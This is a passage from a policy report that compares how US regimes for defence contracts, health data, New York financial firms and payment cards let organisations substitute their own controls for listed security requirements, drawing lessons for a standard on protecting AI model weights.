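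The answer matters more because developers would approve their own facilities. The draft makes the chief security officer or a site security manager the accreditation authority, a role that government officials fill for intelligence facilities. The task force asks whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. It would probably give less assurance about a substitute than about a mantrap, because any visitor to the building can see a mantrap.

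### Approved alternatives in US defence contracts

Clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) requires US defence contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a shorter list derived from SP 800-53. The second revision of SP 800-171 has 110 requirements.

A contractor that wants to depart from a requirement sends a written request to the contracting officer, for consideration by the Defense Department's chief information officer (CIO). The contractor doesn't have to implement the requirement if the CIO's representative decides that it doesn't apply or that the contractor has an "alternative, but equally effective" measure. The contractor can then present the approval when it asks to have the same measure recognized under another contract.

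The customer therefore decides, and the contractor can't rely on the alternative until it has an answer. The test is also stricter than Measure 6.2 of the EU Code, because it compares the alternative with the listed requirement. For example, SP 800-171 calls for encryption that has passed a government validation programme. A contractor with a good but unvalidated product could easily argue that it keeps files secret, but showing that it is equally effective is harder, because the contractor would need evidence of similar quality to validation that the encryption works as designed.

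The department doesn't appear to publish the number of requests it receives under the clause, the share it approves or the reasons for its decisions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "equally effective" is a demanding test or whether contractors rarely apply.

Under CMMC, the department's newer certification programme, an assessor counts an approved alternative as meeting the requirement if the contractor's environment hasn't changed. A weight-security standard could copy this condition, though it should add a review when attackers improve.

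The DFARS clause protects the government's information, so it wouldn't normally apply to weights that a developer trained for the commercial market. A developer with defence contracts could comply fully with the clause and still guard its best model poorly.

### Section 1513 and NIST's planned AI overlays

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 addresses model weights more directly. It directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI that the department acquires, including model weights. The section lists risks for the framework to address, including theft, tampering and insiders. It doesn't name controls for weights, so the department has to decide whether to require encryption, limits on outgoing data or other controls.

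If the department puts the framework into contracts, it will have to decide whether contractors can request alternatives, as they can under the DFARS clause. Using the same procedure would be convenient, but the reviewers would need to understand both AI systems and ordinary office networks.

NIST is planning its own overlays of SP 800-53 for AI systems. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlay for developers is the obvious place for controls on weights, but the paper describes the overlays' intended uses and doesn't name any such controls.

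An earlier NIST publication, SP 800-218A from 2024, is more specific. It suggests protecting weights with measures such as encryption, approval by several people and isolated environments, but offers them as examples that developers should match to the risk. NIST could make the approval suggestion a requirement by including control AC-3(2) in the overlay for developers. It would then have to either name the actions that need two approvals or let each developer name them, as the SL5 task force did.

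## Substitutes the firm approves itself: US health data

American health organisations have judged their own substitute controls for about 20 years. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave them this right in the Security Rule, published in 2003 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule protects electronic patient records at "covered entities", such as hospitals, doctors' practices, pharmacies and health insurers, and at "business associates", the outside firms that handle records for them.

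### Required and addressable specifications

The HHS rule sets out broad duties, called standards, and most of these have more specific measures under them, called implementation specifications. One standard, for example, requires an organisation to let only authorised people and programs access patient records. Its specifications are a unique identifier for each user, a procedure for accessing records in an emergency, automatic logoff, and encryption. HHS labelled the first two "required" and the last two "addressable".

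An organisation must implement every required specification. For an addressable one, it follows the steps in section 164.306(d), as published in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations:

1. Assess whether the specification is "a reasonable and appropriate safeguard in its environment", given how much it would probably help protect the records.
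2. If it is, implement it.
3. If it isn't, document why.
4. Implement "an equivalent alternative measure", but only if that measure is itself reasonable and appropriate.

An organisation that finds no reasonable alternative at step 4 can leave the specification unimplemented without a substitute. HHS's *What is the difference between addressable and required implementation specifications* lists implementing neither the specification nor an alternative as one of the organisation's three choices. The EU Code is stricter, because a developer that deviates from a listed control must always adopt an alternative.

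When organisations choose their security measures, they must consider their size and capabilities, their existing technology, how likely and serious the risks are, and the cost. Cost can therefore count against both the listed measure and the alternative. The organisation must still meet the standard itself and protect records against "reasonably anticipated" threats, so it can't lawfully leave them open to anyone. But those duties are broad, and the organisation is the first to judge whether it has met them.

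The rule has 36 specifications for administrative, physical and technical safeguards. Of these, 22 are addressable, including protection from malicious software, password management and both encryption measures. Some organisations' internal rules give them less choice. According to the Military Health System's *Info Paper Specifications Standards and Implementation* (2015), the Defense Department made all but three of the technical specifications compulsory for its own health programmes.

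### A clinic that doesn't encrypt its laptops

Suppose a clinic keeps the records of 6,000 patients on ten laptops. The clinic relies on an old X-ray program that crashes on encrypted disks, and replacing the program would cost $40,000.

The clinic begins with a risk analysis, which is a required specification. The clinic notes that staff take the laptops home and that a thief could easily steal one. Encryption would help a lot, since the thief couldn't read the disk, but the clinic decides that $40,000 is too much for a practice of its size. Another clinic could decide the opposite on the same facts, because the rule doesn't specify when a cost becomes unreasonable.

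The clinic then considers alternatives. It could lock the laptops in a cabinet overnight, but this wouldn't protect the ones at home. A login password wouldn't help much either, because a thief can remove the disk and read it on another computer. The best option is to keep the records on a server at the clinic and let staff view them remotely, so a stolen laptop contains no records. If the clinic decides this is also too expensive or impractical, it doesn't have to adopt an equivalent alternative.

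| What the clinic concludes | What it must do about encryption |
|---|---|
| Encryption is reasonable and appropriate | Encrypt |
| Encryption isn't, but the server is | Record the reasons and use the server |
| Neither encryption nor any equivalent is | Record the reasons |

HHS expects the written record to include the factors the clinic considered and the results of its risk assessment. The clinic's memo should therefore describe the X-ray program, the price of replacing it, the chance of theft and the number of patients affected. It should also name the alternative, if there is one. The rule doesn't require the clinic to test the alternative or a particular person to sign the memo.

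Under section 164.316 in eCFR, the clinic must keep the memo for six years after writing it or after it was last in effect, whichever is later. It must show the memo to the people responsible for carrying out the procedures, usually its own staff, and review it "periodically".

The clinic doesn't have to send the memo to HHS. Unless HHS audits the clinic or investigates a complaint, outsiders might not read the memo until a laptop goes missing. The clinic must then notify the patients and HHS, and an investigator can ask why it didn't encrypt the laptop. This scrutiny comes late for the patients, but a missing laptop is easy to notice. An AI developer under the same rule might not notice that its model weights had been stolen, so it might never have to produce its memo.

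### What the audits found

HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule. In 2016 and 2017 it audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates, according to its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020). It chose the covered entities at random from groups meant to represent the whole sector, and randomly assigned 63 of them to a security audit. All 41 business associates had a security audit.

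These were desk audits, in which each organisation had ten business days to send in documents. The security audits covered two required specifications, risk analysis (finding out where patient records are and what could happen to them) and risk management (reducing those risks to a reasonable level). Auditors rated each organisation from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 meant it at least substantially met the requirement.

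| Share rated 1 or 2 | Risk analysis | Risk management |
|---|---|---|
| 63 covered entities | 14% | 6% |
| 41 business associates | 17% | 12% |

None of the covered entities got the top rating for risk analysis, and 13 gave no evidence of a serious attempt. Some organisations sent irrelevant documents, including a description of a patient's prescription coverage. Others sent template manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted them, or assumed that buying a security product satisfied the whole rule. Some had planned to encrypt their data but hadn't done so, or had taken too long.

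These results count against self-approval because the decision to use a substitute depends on the risk analysis. A clinic that doesn't know where its records are can't sensibly decide that encrypting them is unreasonable. But risk analysis is compulsory and the organisations still failed at it, so making encryption compulsory wouldn't guarantee that they did it. An auditor could, however, find an unencrypted laptop far more easily than a flaw in a risk analysis.

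The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) found that the office's audits had covered only 8 of 180 requirements and none of the physical or technical safeguards. The audits therefore produced no data on how many organisations had replaced encryption or whether the replacements worked.

The follow-up was also weak. The Office for Civil Rights found serious problems at more than 70 organisations but opened only three compliance reviews, one of them about security. It didn't require the other organisations to fix anything. When the HHS Office of Inspector General reported in November 2024, the Office for Civil Rights had run no audits since 2017, which it blamed on a lack of money.

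The HHS Office of Inspector General made four recommendations and now lists three as implemented, including one to extend audits to physical and technical safeguards. The fourth called for standards to ensure that organisations correct their failings in good time, and the inspector general closed it as unimplemented on 15 July 2026. The Office for Civil Rights had objected that an organisation could choose to pay a penalty instead of correcting a problem. The inspector general replied that paying a penalty doesn't release anyone from the rule.

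Thaw recommended wider use of the health-data model in 2013, partly because security officers at large companies liked it. The audit results don't necessarily contradict those officers, since more than half of the healthcare providers in the programme were individual practitioners rather than hospitals or pharmacies. A leading AI developer has more in common with those large companies and can afford a proper risk analysis, but that doesn't make it an impartial judge of its own substitutes.

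HHS oversees too many clinics to read each one's written reasons for a substitute, but a regulator overseeing only a few AI developers could read all of theirs. A weight-security standard that lets firms approve their own substitutes should at least require them to send their reasons to someone outside the firm, as the EU Code does.

### M.D. Anderson and "a mechanism"

The best-known court case on HIPAA encryption began with the loss of three unencrypted devices at M.D. Anderson, a cancer centre at the University of Texas. In 2012 a thief stole a laptop with data on 29,021 people, and a trainee lost a USB drive with data on more than 2,000. In 2013 a visiting researcher lost another drive, with data on nearly 3,600.

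HHS fined the centre $4,348,000. The centre appealed to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and HHS then conceded that it couldn't defend a fine of more than $450,000. The court cancelled the whole penalty. In *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*, Judge Oldham (2021) gave four reasons, the first of which concerned the wording of the encryption specification.

The specification is to "implement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt" patient data. M.D. Anderson's policy required staff to encrypt data on portable devices, and the centre had given them a tool and trained them to use it. It also had ways to encrypt emails and some files. The court held that this was "a mechanism". The three unencrypted devices showed that some staff had ignored the policy, or that the centre hadn't enforced it rigorously enough, but the specification set no standard for how well a mechanism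 had to work.

The right to substitute played no part in the ruling. M.D. Anderson had accepted that encryption was reasonable and had tried to provide it, so Oldham did not consider the "addressable" label. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether HHS could challenge a bad substitute, but it shows that a listed control can be worded so loosely that a regulator can't punish obvious gaps.

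Such loose wording would also lower the standard for substitutes, because an alternative has to be "equivalent" to the listed measure. If a policy that staff sometimes ignore satisfies the listed measure, a firm could argue that its alternative needs to be no better.

HHS might have had a stronger case under the risk-management specification. It requires measures "sufficient to reduce risks" to a reasonable level, which at least makes it relevant whether the measures work. A drafter could also avoid the problem by requiring encryption of every stored copy, so that a single unencrypted copy would violate the rule.

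The court worried that this kind of strictness would make an organisation liable if it paid for military-grade encryption on a million USB drives and someone at the factory forgot three of them. That worry is reasonable for hospitals, whose data is spread across thousands of devices. But an AI developer should have few enough complete copies of its best model to check them all, and losing one copy is enough to expose the whole model.

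The second reason concerned a separate HIPAA rule against disclosing patient data. HHS had treated any loss of data as a disclosure, but the court held that an organisation discloses information only if it acts to release it and someone outside receives it. A weight-security rule that forbids only "disclosure" could therefore fail to cover theft at all. Requiring protection against unauthorised copying would be safer.

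The third reason matters most for a regulator that judges substitutes one at a time. M.D. Anderson pointed out that the hospital Cedars-Sinai had lost an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients and paid no penalty. HHS replied that it judged each case on its facts, but it didn't explain why these two cases deserved such different treatment, and the court found this unlawful. An AI regulator that accepts one developer's substitute and rejects a similar one would face the same complaint. It should keep a record of each decision and its reasons from the beginning. (The fourth reason concerned the size of the penalties.)

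Lawyers largely agreed on the ruling's practical importance to hospitals, but it binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit. Erin Dunlap, a health lawyer quoted in *Lessons Learned from Overturned $4.3 Million HIPAA Penalty* (2021), called it a "game changer" but noted that it had limited authority as precedent.

### The proposal to end the distinction

In January 2025 HHS proposed to rewrite the Security Rule. Organisations would have to treat every implementation specification as mandatory, with "specific, limited exceptions", according to the National Law Review. The clinic with the old X-ray program would have to encrypt its laptops unless it fitted one of the exceptions. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) lists other proposed duties, including multi-factor authentication, a yearly simulated attack and a yearly audit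 of compliance.

HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) gives several reasons for the rewrite. Healthcare had come to depend much more on computers, cyberattacks had increased, and investigators kept finding the same failings. HHS also cited court decisions that affected its enforcement, including *M.D. Anderson*, in which the court had told it to propose a new rule if it wanted to demand more than "a mechanism". It was also concerned that organisations were treating "addressable" as "optional".

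Reported breaches affecting at least 500 people rose 87% between 2016 and 2022, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. This doesn't show that flexibility caused the rise, because criminals also became more active over those years and there was no similar group of hospitals under a fixed list of requirements to compare. The failings that investigators found are better evidence, since they concern what organisations did rather than how often criminals attacked them.

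HHS estimated that its proposal would cost about $9 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four. Much of the opposition was about this cost. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*, the department received nearly 5,000 comments. In December 2025 the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives and more than 100 hospital systems and other providers asked it to withdraw the proposal, objecting to the financial burden and calling the deadlines unreasonable. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) adds that they considered the proposal inconsistent with the Trump administration's policy of deregulation.

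The new rule is still a proposal, although some websites describe it as final. HHS had planned to finish it in May 2026 but has moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified it as a "long-term action". The current Security Rule stays in effect in the meantime, according to HHS's web page on the proposal, *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*. A health organisation can therefore still approve its own alternative to encryption.

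The final version may well be weaker. Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk the most. Troutman Pepper Locke also thinks a revised version is the most likely outcome, though it notes that the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, the largest health data breach in US history, adds pressure against weakening the proposals.

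The delay shows how hard it can be to remove a choice once organisations have relied on it for years. But the hospitals' main objection, cost, would be weaker for model weights. HIPAA applies to both single doctors and national hospital chains, so a measure that a chain can easily afford may be a serious expense for a doctor. The large developers covered by the American state laws can hardly argue that encryption is unaffordable. If a weight-security standard allows substitutes, it could leave cost out of the test, or require firms that cite cost to provide figures.

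### A named officer under New York's financial rule

New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR 500, also lets a firm approve its own substitutes, but the firm's chief information security officer (CISO) must make the decision.

| Encryption of stored data | HIPAA Security Rule | 23 NYCRR 500 |
|---|---|---|
| When a firm may leave it out | Encryption isn't "reasonable and appropriate" | Encryption is "infeasible" |
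| What the firm must use instead | An equivalent measure, if one is reasonable and appropriate | Effective compensating controls |
| Who approves the substitute | Nobody in particular | The CISO, in writing |
| When the firm must review it | Periodically, as needed | At least once a year |

"Infeasible" is a stricter test than "not reasonable and appropriate". If the clinic were a small insurer in New York, it would struggle to call encryption infeasible when $40,000 would solve the problem. A New York firm that doesn't encrypt must also secure the data some other way, as well as explain its decision. Since the department amended the rule in 2023, firms have not been allowed to substitute another control for encryption when data travels over outside networks.

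For multi-factor authentication, the CISO may approve "reasonably equivalent or more secure" controls in writing without finding that the usual method is infeasible. As with encryption, the CISO must review these controls at least once a year. The rule therefore sets a stricter condition for replacing encryption, but it is clearer about how secure a substitute for multi-factor authentication must be. A weight-security standard could combine the two requirements.

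Requiring the CISO's signature helps a regulator because its absence is easy to prove. An inspector who finds unencrypted files can ask for the CISO's approval, and if there isn't one, the firm has broken the rule even if its other controls were good. The yearly review also forces the firm to reconsider a substitute after attackers improve or the original obstacle disappears. The EU Code sets no deadline for reviewing its substitutes.

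The signature may also help security staff who, like those Thaw interviewed, struggle to justify unpopular measures to their managers. Under New York's rule, a CISO who thinks a substitute is too weak can refuse to sign, and the firm then can't lawfully use the substitute in place of the listed control. In payment-card security, an outside assessor must also examine the substitute.

A CISO still works for the firm, and an executive who wants to launch a product can pressure or replace them. The rule partly addresses this by requiring the CISO and the firm's highest-ranking executive to sign a yearly statement to the department that either confirms the firm materially complied or identifies where it didn't. But the firm doesn't routinely send in its reasons for each substitute, so the department may know who approved a substitute but not that it is weak.

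## Substitutes an outside assessor checks: payment cards

A large firm that replaces a control listed in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) usually has to convince an outside assessor. The standard covers shops, banks and anyone else who stores, processes or transmits card data.

### Who writes, enforces and checks the standard

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed the PCI Security Standards Council to write common rules, according to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020). The current version of those rules, the council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), has 12 main requirements, such as protecting stored card data, with many detailed ones under them.

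The card brands enforce PCI DSS, along with acquirers, the banks that handle card payments for merchants. The PCI Security Standards Council confirmed in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* that it doesn't enforce the standard itself. A merchant sends its compliance report to its acquirer to keep its account active. The standard's force comes mostly from contracts, since it isn't US federal law and only a few state laws refer to it. According to Rahaman and colleagues, a merchant that lies in its paperwork would probably face no direct legal penalty, but a card brand may fine it if noncompliance leads to a breach.

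The Council approves two kinds of outside firm to check compliance. Approved Scanning Vendors use software to probe a merchant's website remotely for known flaws. Qualified Security Assessors visit the company being assessed, examine its systems and interview its staff.

The card brands and banks set their own thresholds for these checks. Merchants with more than six million card transactions a year generally need a visit from an assessor, and those with between one and six million sometimes do. Smaller merchants fill in a questionnaire about themselves and have their websites scanned every three months. Most merchants are small, so most never have a visit from an assessor.

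The firm under assessment chooses and pays its own assessor. AI developers also choose and pay their own auditors under the Illinois audit law, but the law bars fees that depend on the result. Even when fees are fixed in advance, an assessor who often gives failing results may lose clients to a more lenient competitor.

### Compensating controls and the customized approach

A compensating control is for a firm that can't meet a requirement as written because of a "legitimate and documented" technical or business constraint, usually an old system it can't update. The customized approach, which the Council introduced in 2022, is for a firm that could meet the requirement as written but prefers another method. The firm has to meet a short objective that the standard gives for that requirement, instead of using the listed control.

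| | Compensating control | Customized approach |
|---|---|---|
| When a firm may use it | A documented constraint prevents the listed control | The firm chooses to |
| What the substitute must achieve | The requirement's "intent and rigor", with a similar level of defence | The stated objective, with at least the protection of the listed control |
| What the firm documents | The constraint, the added risk, and how it tests and maintains the substitute | A controls matrix, a targeted risk analysis, test results and evidence from monitoring |
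| Who tests it | The firm; the assessor then decides whether it is sufficient | The firm; the assessor then devises and runs further tests |
| Renewal | New documents and an assessor's review every year | A new risk analysis every year, with senior management's approval |

The test is slightly stricter for a firm that uses its own design by choice. This makes sense because that firm can always go back to the listed control, while a firm with an old system may have no perfect alternative. The EU Code gives developers the same free choice but doesn't explicitly require protection equal to the listed control.

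A compensating control must also go "above and beyond" the rest of the standard, which stops a firm from counting one control twice. For example, PCI DSS requires firms to encrypt administrators' passwords sent over a network. A firm that can't do this can't substitute complex passwords and locking accounts after repeated failed logins, because the standard already requires both measures for passwords and neither stops a thief from reading an unencrypted password as it crosses the network.

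The standard also gives an example of a substitute that can succeed, for when a supplier hasn't yet released an update for a flaw in a firm's system. The firm could separate that system from the rest of its network, allow only the necessary devices to connect to it, and monitor all traffic that reaches it. These measures don't repair the flaw, but together they make it much harder to exploit.

Measure 6.2 of the EU Code has no explicit rule against double counting. A developer could replace encryption of stored weights with guards and access limits that the Code already lists, and claim that together they achieve the objective. An "above and beyond" rule would require the developer to add a new safeguard.

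A firm can't use a compensating control to excuse a past failure. If it skipped a task due six months ago, it has failed the requirement for that period, however good its other defences were.

The weakest part of the rule is probably the requirement for a constraint. The standard doesn't define a "legitimate" business constraint, so the assessor has to judge whether a high price is enough. It also sets no deadline for ending the constraint, and the compensating controls worksheet has no space for a plan to remove it. McDermott Will & Emery's *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change* describes compensating controls as the shorter-term option, but a firm could keep renewing one for as long as it keeps the old system.

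### One requirement through the customized approach

A firm normally meets Requirement 5.3.1 by running anti-malware software that updates automatically. In 2022 the PCI Security Standards Council used this requirement as an example and described a firm that had its own way "to detect and address the latest malware threats".

Suppose a payment company has 400 identical servers that run only the 60 programs on an approved list. Ordinary anti-malware software recognises known malicious programs, so it needs constant updates as criminals write new ones. The company wants to use its list in place of these updates, because the servers block any program that isn't on the list, even one nobody has seen before.

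The company first writes a controls matrix, which describes the control and explains how it meets the objective. The matrix has to cover how the servers enforce the list, who can change the list, and how staff would learn that a server had blocked something.

The company then writes a targeted risk analysis, which must show that the control protects at least as well as the listed requirement, according to *PCI DSS v4.0*, a post on the Council's blog (Goodspeed, 2022). The approved list should do better than anti-malware software against a brand-new malicious program. It may do worse if an attacker hides instructions in a document that an approved program opens, because the only program running is an approved one. An honest analysis would include this weakness, and the company might decide to block such instructions as well. Senior management must approve the documents, and the company must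 repeat the analysis at least every 12 months, according to a copy of the requirement on WithPCI.

The company also has to test the control. It could, for example, try to run harmless test programs on a sample of servers. It has to record the methods, date and results in the matrix. The company must also monitor the control between assessments and keep evidence that it still works.

The assessor reads all this and devises new tests, because the standard specifies what to examine only for listed controls and can't do so for one the company invented. The assessor might choose 20 of the 400 servers, without the company's influence, and try to start an unlisted program on each. A better assessor would also hide instructions in a document, and check whether one administrator could add a program to the list without anyone else noticing.

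If the control fails, the company has to redesign it or go back to automatic updates. It can't add a compensating control to make up for the failure.

Under the standard, a customized control should "meet or exceed" the security of the listed one, but the assessor tests only whether it meets the objective. The company argues in its risk analysis that the protection is equal, and the assessor confirms that the argument is there. A weak control could therefore pass if the objective is loose and the analysis is well written.

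Strictly worded objectives are also hard to apply. For Requirement 1.3.1, on incoming network traffic, Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) gives the outcome as "Unauthorized traffic cannot enter the CDE" (the part of a network that handles card data). No firewall can guarantee that, so the assessor has to compare the substitute with the listed control instead, as with the EU Code's objectives on preventing access. It would be simpler to require the assessor to test both controls against the same attacks whenever possible.

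The standard also expects the company to understand the assessor's tests beforehand and to agree with the assessor that the control meets the objective. This avoids wasted effort and accidental damage to live systems. But a company that knows which tests are coming can prepare only for those, so a standard for model weights should probably let the assessor keep some tests secret.

### Requirements and firms that can't use it

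Firms can't use the customized approach for requirements that have no stated objective. One is Requirement 3.3.1, which forbids firms from keeping security codes and PINs after a bank has authorised a payment. A substitute is hard to imagine, since the only way to achieve the result is not to keep the data. The standard also excludes supplementary requirements about keeping security working day to day, such as detecting failed controls promptly and reviewing everyone's access every six months.

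A weight-security standard could exclude similar requirements from substitution. A developer might have a good alternative to a particular kind of encryption, but there is little reason to let the developer replace the logs or access reviews an assessor would use to judge that alternative. The EU Code has no such exclusions.

Firms that assess themselves by questionnaire can't use the customized approach either, unless they arrange a full assessment. They can still use compensating controls and record them in the questionnaire. A small shop may therefore be the only one to examine its compensating control before its bank receives the questionnaire, much as American clinics approve their own substitutes.

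Even a full assessment doesn't always involve an outsider, because the standard allows an Internal Security Assessor, a trained employee of the firm, to assess customized controls. The card brand or acquirer can require an outside assessor or restrict the customized approach in other ways, so a firm has to ask before it spends money on a new design. A standard for model weights would be safer if it required an outside assessor in every case, and the few large developers it would cover can afford one.

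### The Council's 2026 guidance

In June 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council published guidance on compensating controls and the customized approach, which it described as "often misunderstood". The guidance adds no new requirements. Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS* (2026) says organisations often confuse compensating controls with the customized approach. Forvis Mazars sells assessments and related advice, so it gains when clients find the rules difficult, but the Council's account supports its claim.

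The confusion matters because each option has a condition that the other lacks. A firm that treats a customized control as a compensating one may invent a constraint to justify a choice it was free to make, while one making the opposite mistake may use the customized approach to escape a requirement it has failed. The PCI Security Standards Council had already warned in 2022 that the customized approach wasn't a workaround and that a firm shouldn't turn to it after discovering a failure during an assessment.

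A firm can use both options for one requirement. The payment company could keep its approved list on most servers, claim a compensating control for a few old ones that can't enforce the list, and run ordinary anti-malware software on office computers. It would have to document each substitute separately, and each would have to pass on its own. This rule makes sense for AI developers too, because a control that suits a research cluster may not suit the servers that customers use.

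The guidance also stresses that documents should make sense without unwritten background knowledge. If they are incomplete, the assessor may be unable to confirm that a control works, even if it does. The next assessor, or a bank that questions the result, would also have to rely on the documents to follow the reasoning. That may still seem unfair to a firm with good engineers and bad paperwork.

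The guidance reaffirms that an assessor who helped design or implement a control can't also assess it. One reason is that few people want to report that their own work has failed. Independence matters even more under the customized approach, because the assessor also writes the tests. Someone who didn't think of instructions hidden in documents when designing the approved list is unlikely to think of them when writing the tests.

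The ban applies to individuals rather than whole companies. Goodspeed explains that an assessment company may advise a client on a customized control if it keeps its advisers separate from its assessors. One employee could therefore design the approved list and a colleague could assess it the following month. The colleague would bring a fresh view but might still hesitate to fail a control that their company had sold to the client.

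A weight-security standard could extend the ban to the whole company. This would remove the conflict, but few companies may understand both AI systems and state-level attackers, and a developer that hired one for advice would lose it as an assessor. The Council discourages outside design partly because a firm that needs an assessor's help to design a control may struggle to maintain it after the assessor leaves.

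The Council also invited comments on the current version of PCI DSS in June 2026, according to *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Malone, 2026). The next version may therefore change either option.

### A deliberately flawed shop

Rahaman and colleagues tested part of this system by building an online shop with 35 security flaws. An outside scanner could detect 29 of them, and the Council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those 29. The six that a scanner could not detect concerned data inside the shop's database, such as unencrypted card numbers, which cannot be checked remotely.

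The researchers then ordered scans from six companies, four of them approved by the Council. The companies that published or quoted yearly prices charged between $250 and $2,995. After each company's first scan, the researchers fixed only what the company told them to fix and repeated the scan until they had a certificate.

| Scanner | Approved by the Council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left after certification |
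|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4, which share a system | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

Every company certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None noticed that customers' login details travelled over an unencrypted connection, and none found the two login pages where an attacker could send commands to the database.

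Some companies detected flaws but did not require the shop to fix them. All six saw that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the Council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two made the researchers close it. Scanners 1 and 4 found 17 flaws and let seven of them remain. Five of the six companies broke the guidelines according to the body of the paper, or all six according to the abstract.

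The best scanner also reported a database flaw that didn't exist, and the researchers had to change working code to get their certificate. An assessor who applies a standard test mechanically could likewise make a firm change a good substitute.

Rahaman and colleagues suggest that a scanning company might earn more by being lenient, since merchants may leave a company whose scans they keep failing. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers couldn't see why a company had let a flaw pass. Six companies are also too few to show whether approved scanners do better than unapproved ones.

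The study covered automated scans, not visits by assessors or substitute controls. An assessor who spends weeks at a firm should find much more than software that costs $250 a year. But the scanners had the easier job, since the guidelines listed the known flaws to look for and which of them should fail a shop. An assessor judging a new substitute has no such list, and has the same commercial reason to keep the client happy.

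The researchers also checked 1,203 real websites that accept card payments, using 17 tests that wouldn't disturb them. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. That figure sounds worse than it is, because the most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was loading outside scripts without checking whether anyone had altered them, which an attacker can exploit only with some extra work. Fourteen percent of the sites sent sensitive information unencrypted. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because the banks require it, but couldn't confirm this for each one.

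When the researchers reported their results, the Council said it regularly warned scanning companies or removed them from its approved list after feedback from customers. It also kept changing its own test sites so that scanning companies couldn't learn the answers. Changing the tests is a good idea that a body approving assessors for weight security could copy. Customer feedback is less reliable, because a merchant that gets an easy certificate has little reason to complain.

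The banks and card brands are supposed to catch what the scanners miss, but they receive reports from millions of merchants every quarter, and Rahaman and colleagues doubt that anyone reads them all carefully. Questionnaires don't help much either. A scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest one. A regulator of AI developers would have only a few companies to oversee, so it could even repeat some of the tests itself.

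### Industry figures on compliance

The best-known compliance figures come from Verizon, which sells PCI DSS assessments. According to Inside Privacy's *Verizon Report Concludes That Industry's Compliance with PCI Standards Remains Low*, an early edition of Verizon's report was based on assessments by Verizon staff and on breach investigations. Verizon's clients may differ from other firms, and Verizon has a commercial interest in showing that compliance is difficult and worth paying for.

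Verizon reports the share of organisations that had every control in place at an interim assessment, which can reveal lapsed controls. The share was 7.5% in 2012, according to Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report*, and 37% in 2015, according to its *Payment Security Report* (2016). It reached 55.4% in 2016 but fell to 27.9% by 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. Verizon's *The state of PCI DSS compliance* describes a significant improvement in 2020.

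In these figures, a firm that lacks one control counts the same as a firm that lacks fifty. In 2015, when 63% of organisations fell short of full compliance, the average share of missing controls was only 7.4%. A gap that small may be tolerable for card data, but it could be serious for model weights, because one missing control may be enough for a thief to copy the whole file.

The low figures suggest that firms let controls lapse between yearly assessments. A substitute may be especially likely to lapse, since the firm must maintain it without a supplier's instructions or other firms' experience. PCI DSS partly addresses this by requiring firms to monitor their customized controls all year.

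Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* also states that the company investigated nearly 300 card-data breaches between 2010 and 2016, and that none of the breached organisations was fully compliant at the time. This suggests that compliance helps, because if 20% of all firms were fully compliant and compliance made no difference, about 60 of the breached organisations would have been fully compliant.

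But the investigators knew that a breach had occurred, so they probably searched harder than an ordinary assessor would and found gaps that an assessor would have missed. Certified firms can also be breached, as the American retailer Target was in 2013, when it was officially compliant and thieves took the details of 40 million cards. Verizon's figure is therefore better evidence for the value of the controls than for that of the certificate.

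Verizon has also analysed the use of compensating controls, beginning with its 2015 report, which it believed was the first in the industry to do so. These figures can show how much assessors have to judge, but not whether the substitutes protected card data as well as the listed controls would have. The data also end in 2020, two years before the Council introduced the customized approach, so they can't show how well assessors judge a substitute a firm has freely chosen.

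## Substitutes a government regulator approves: pipelines, chemical plants and power grids

A payment-card firm pays the assessor who judges its substitute, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. A government regulator has no such reason, but its staff is limited, and firms can't take their requests elsewhere when that staff falls behind. The American regulators of pipelines and chemical plants both built up long queues. On the power grid, advance approval of exceptions is about to end, partly because of the paperwork.

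### The Colonial attack and TSA's list of measures

In May 2021 criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Colonial shut down its pipeline, which disrupted petrol supplies along the US East Coast. A transport official later told senators that the attackers had used an outdated remote-access account without multi-factor authentication, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

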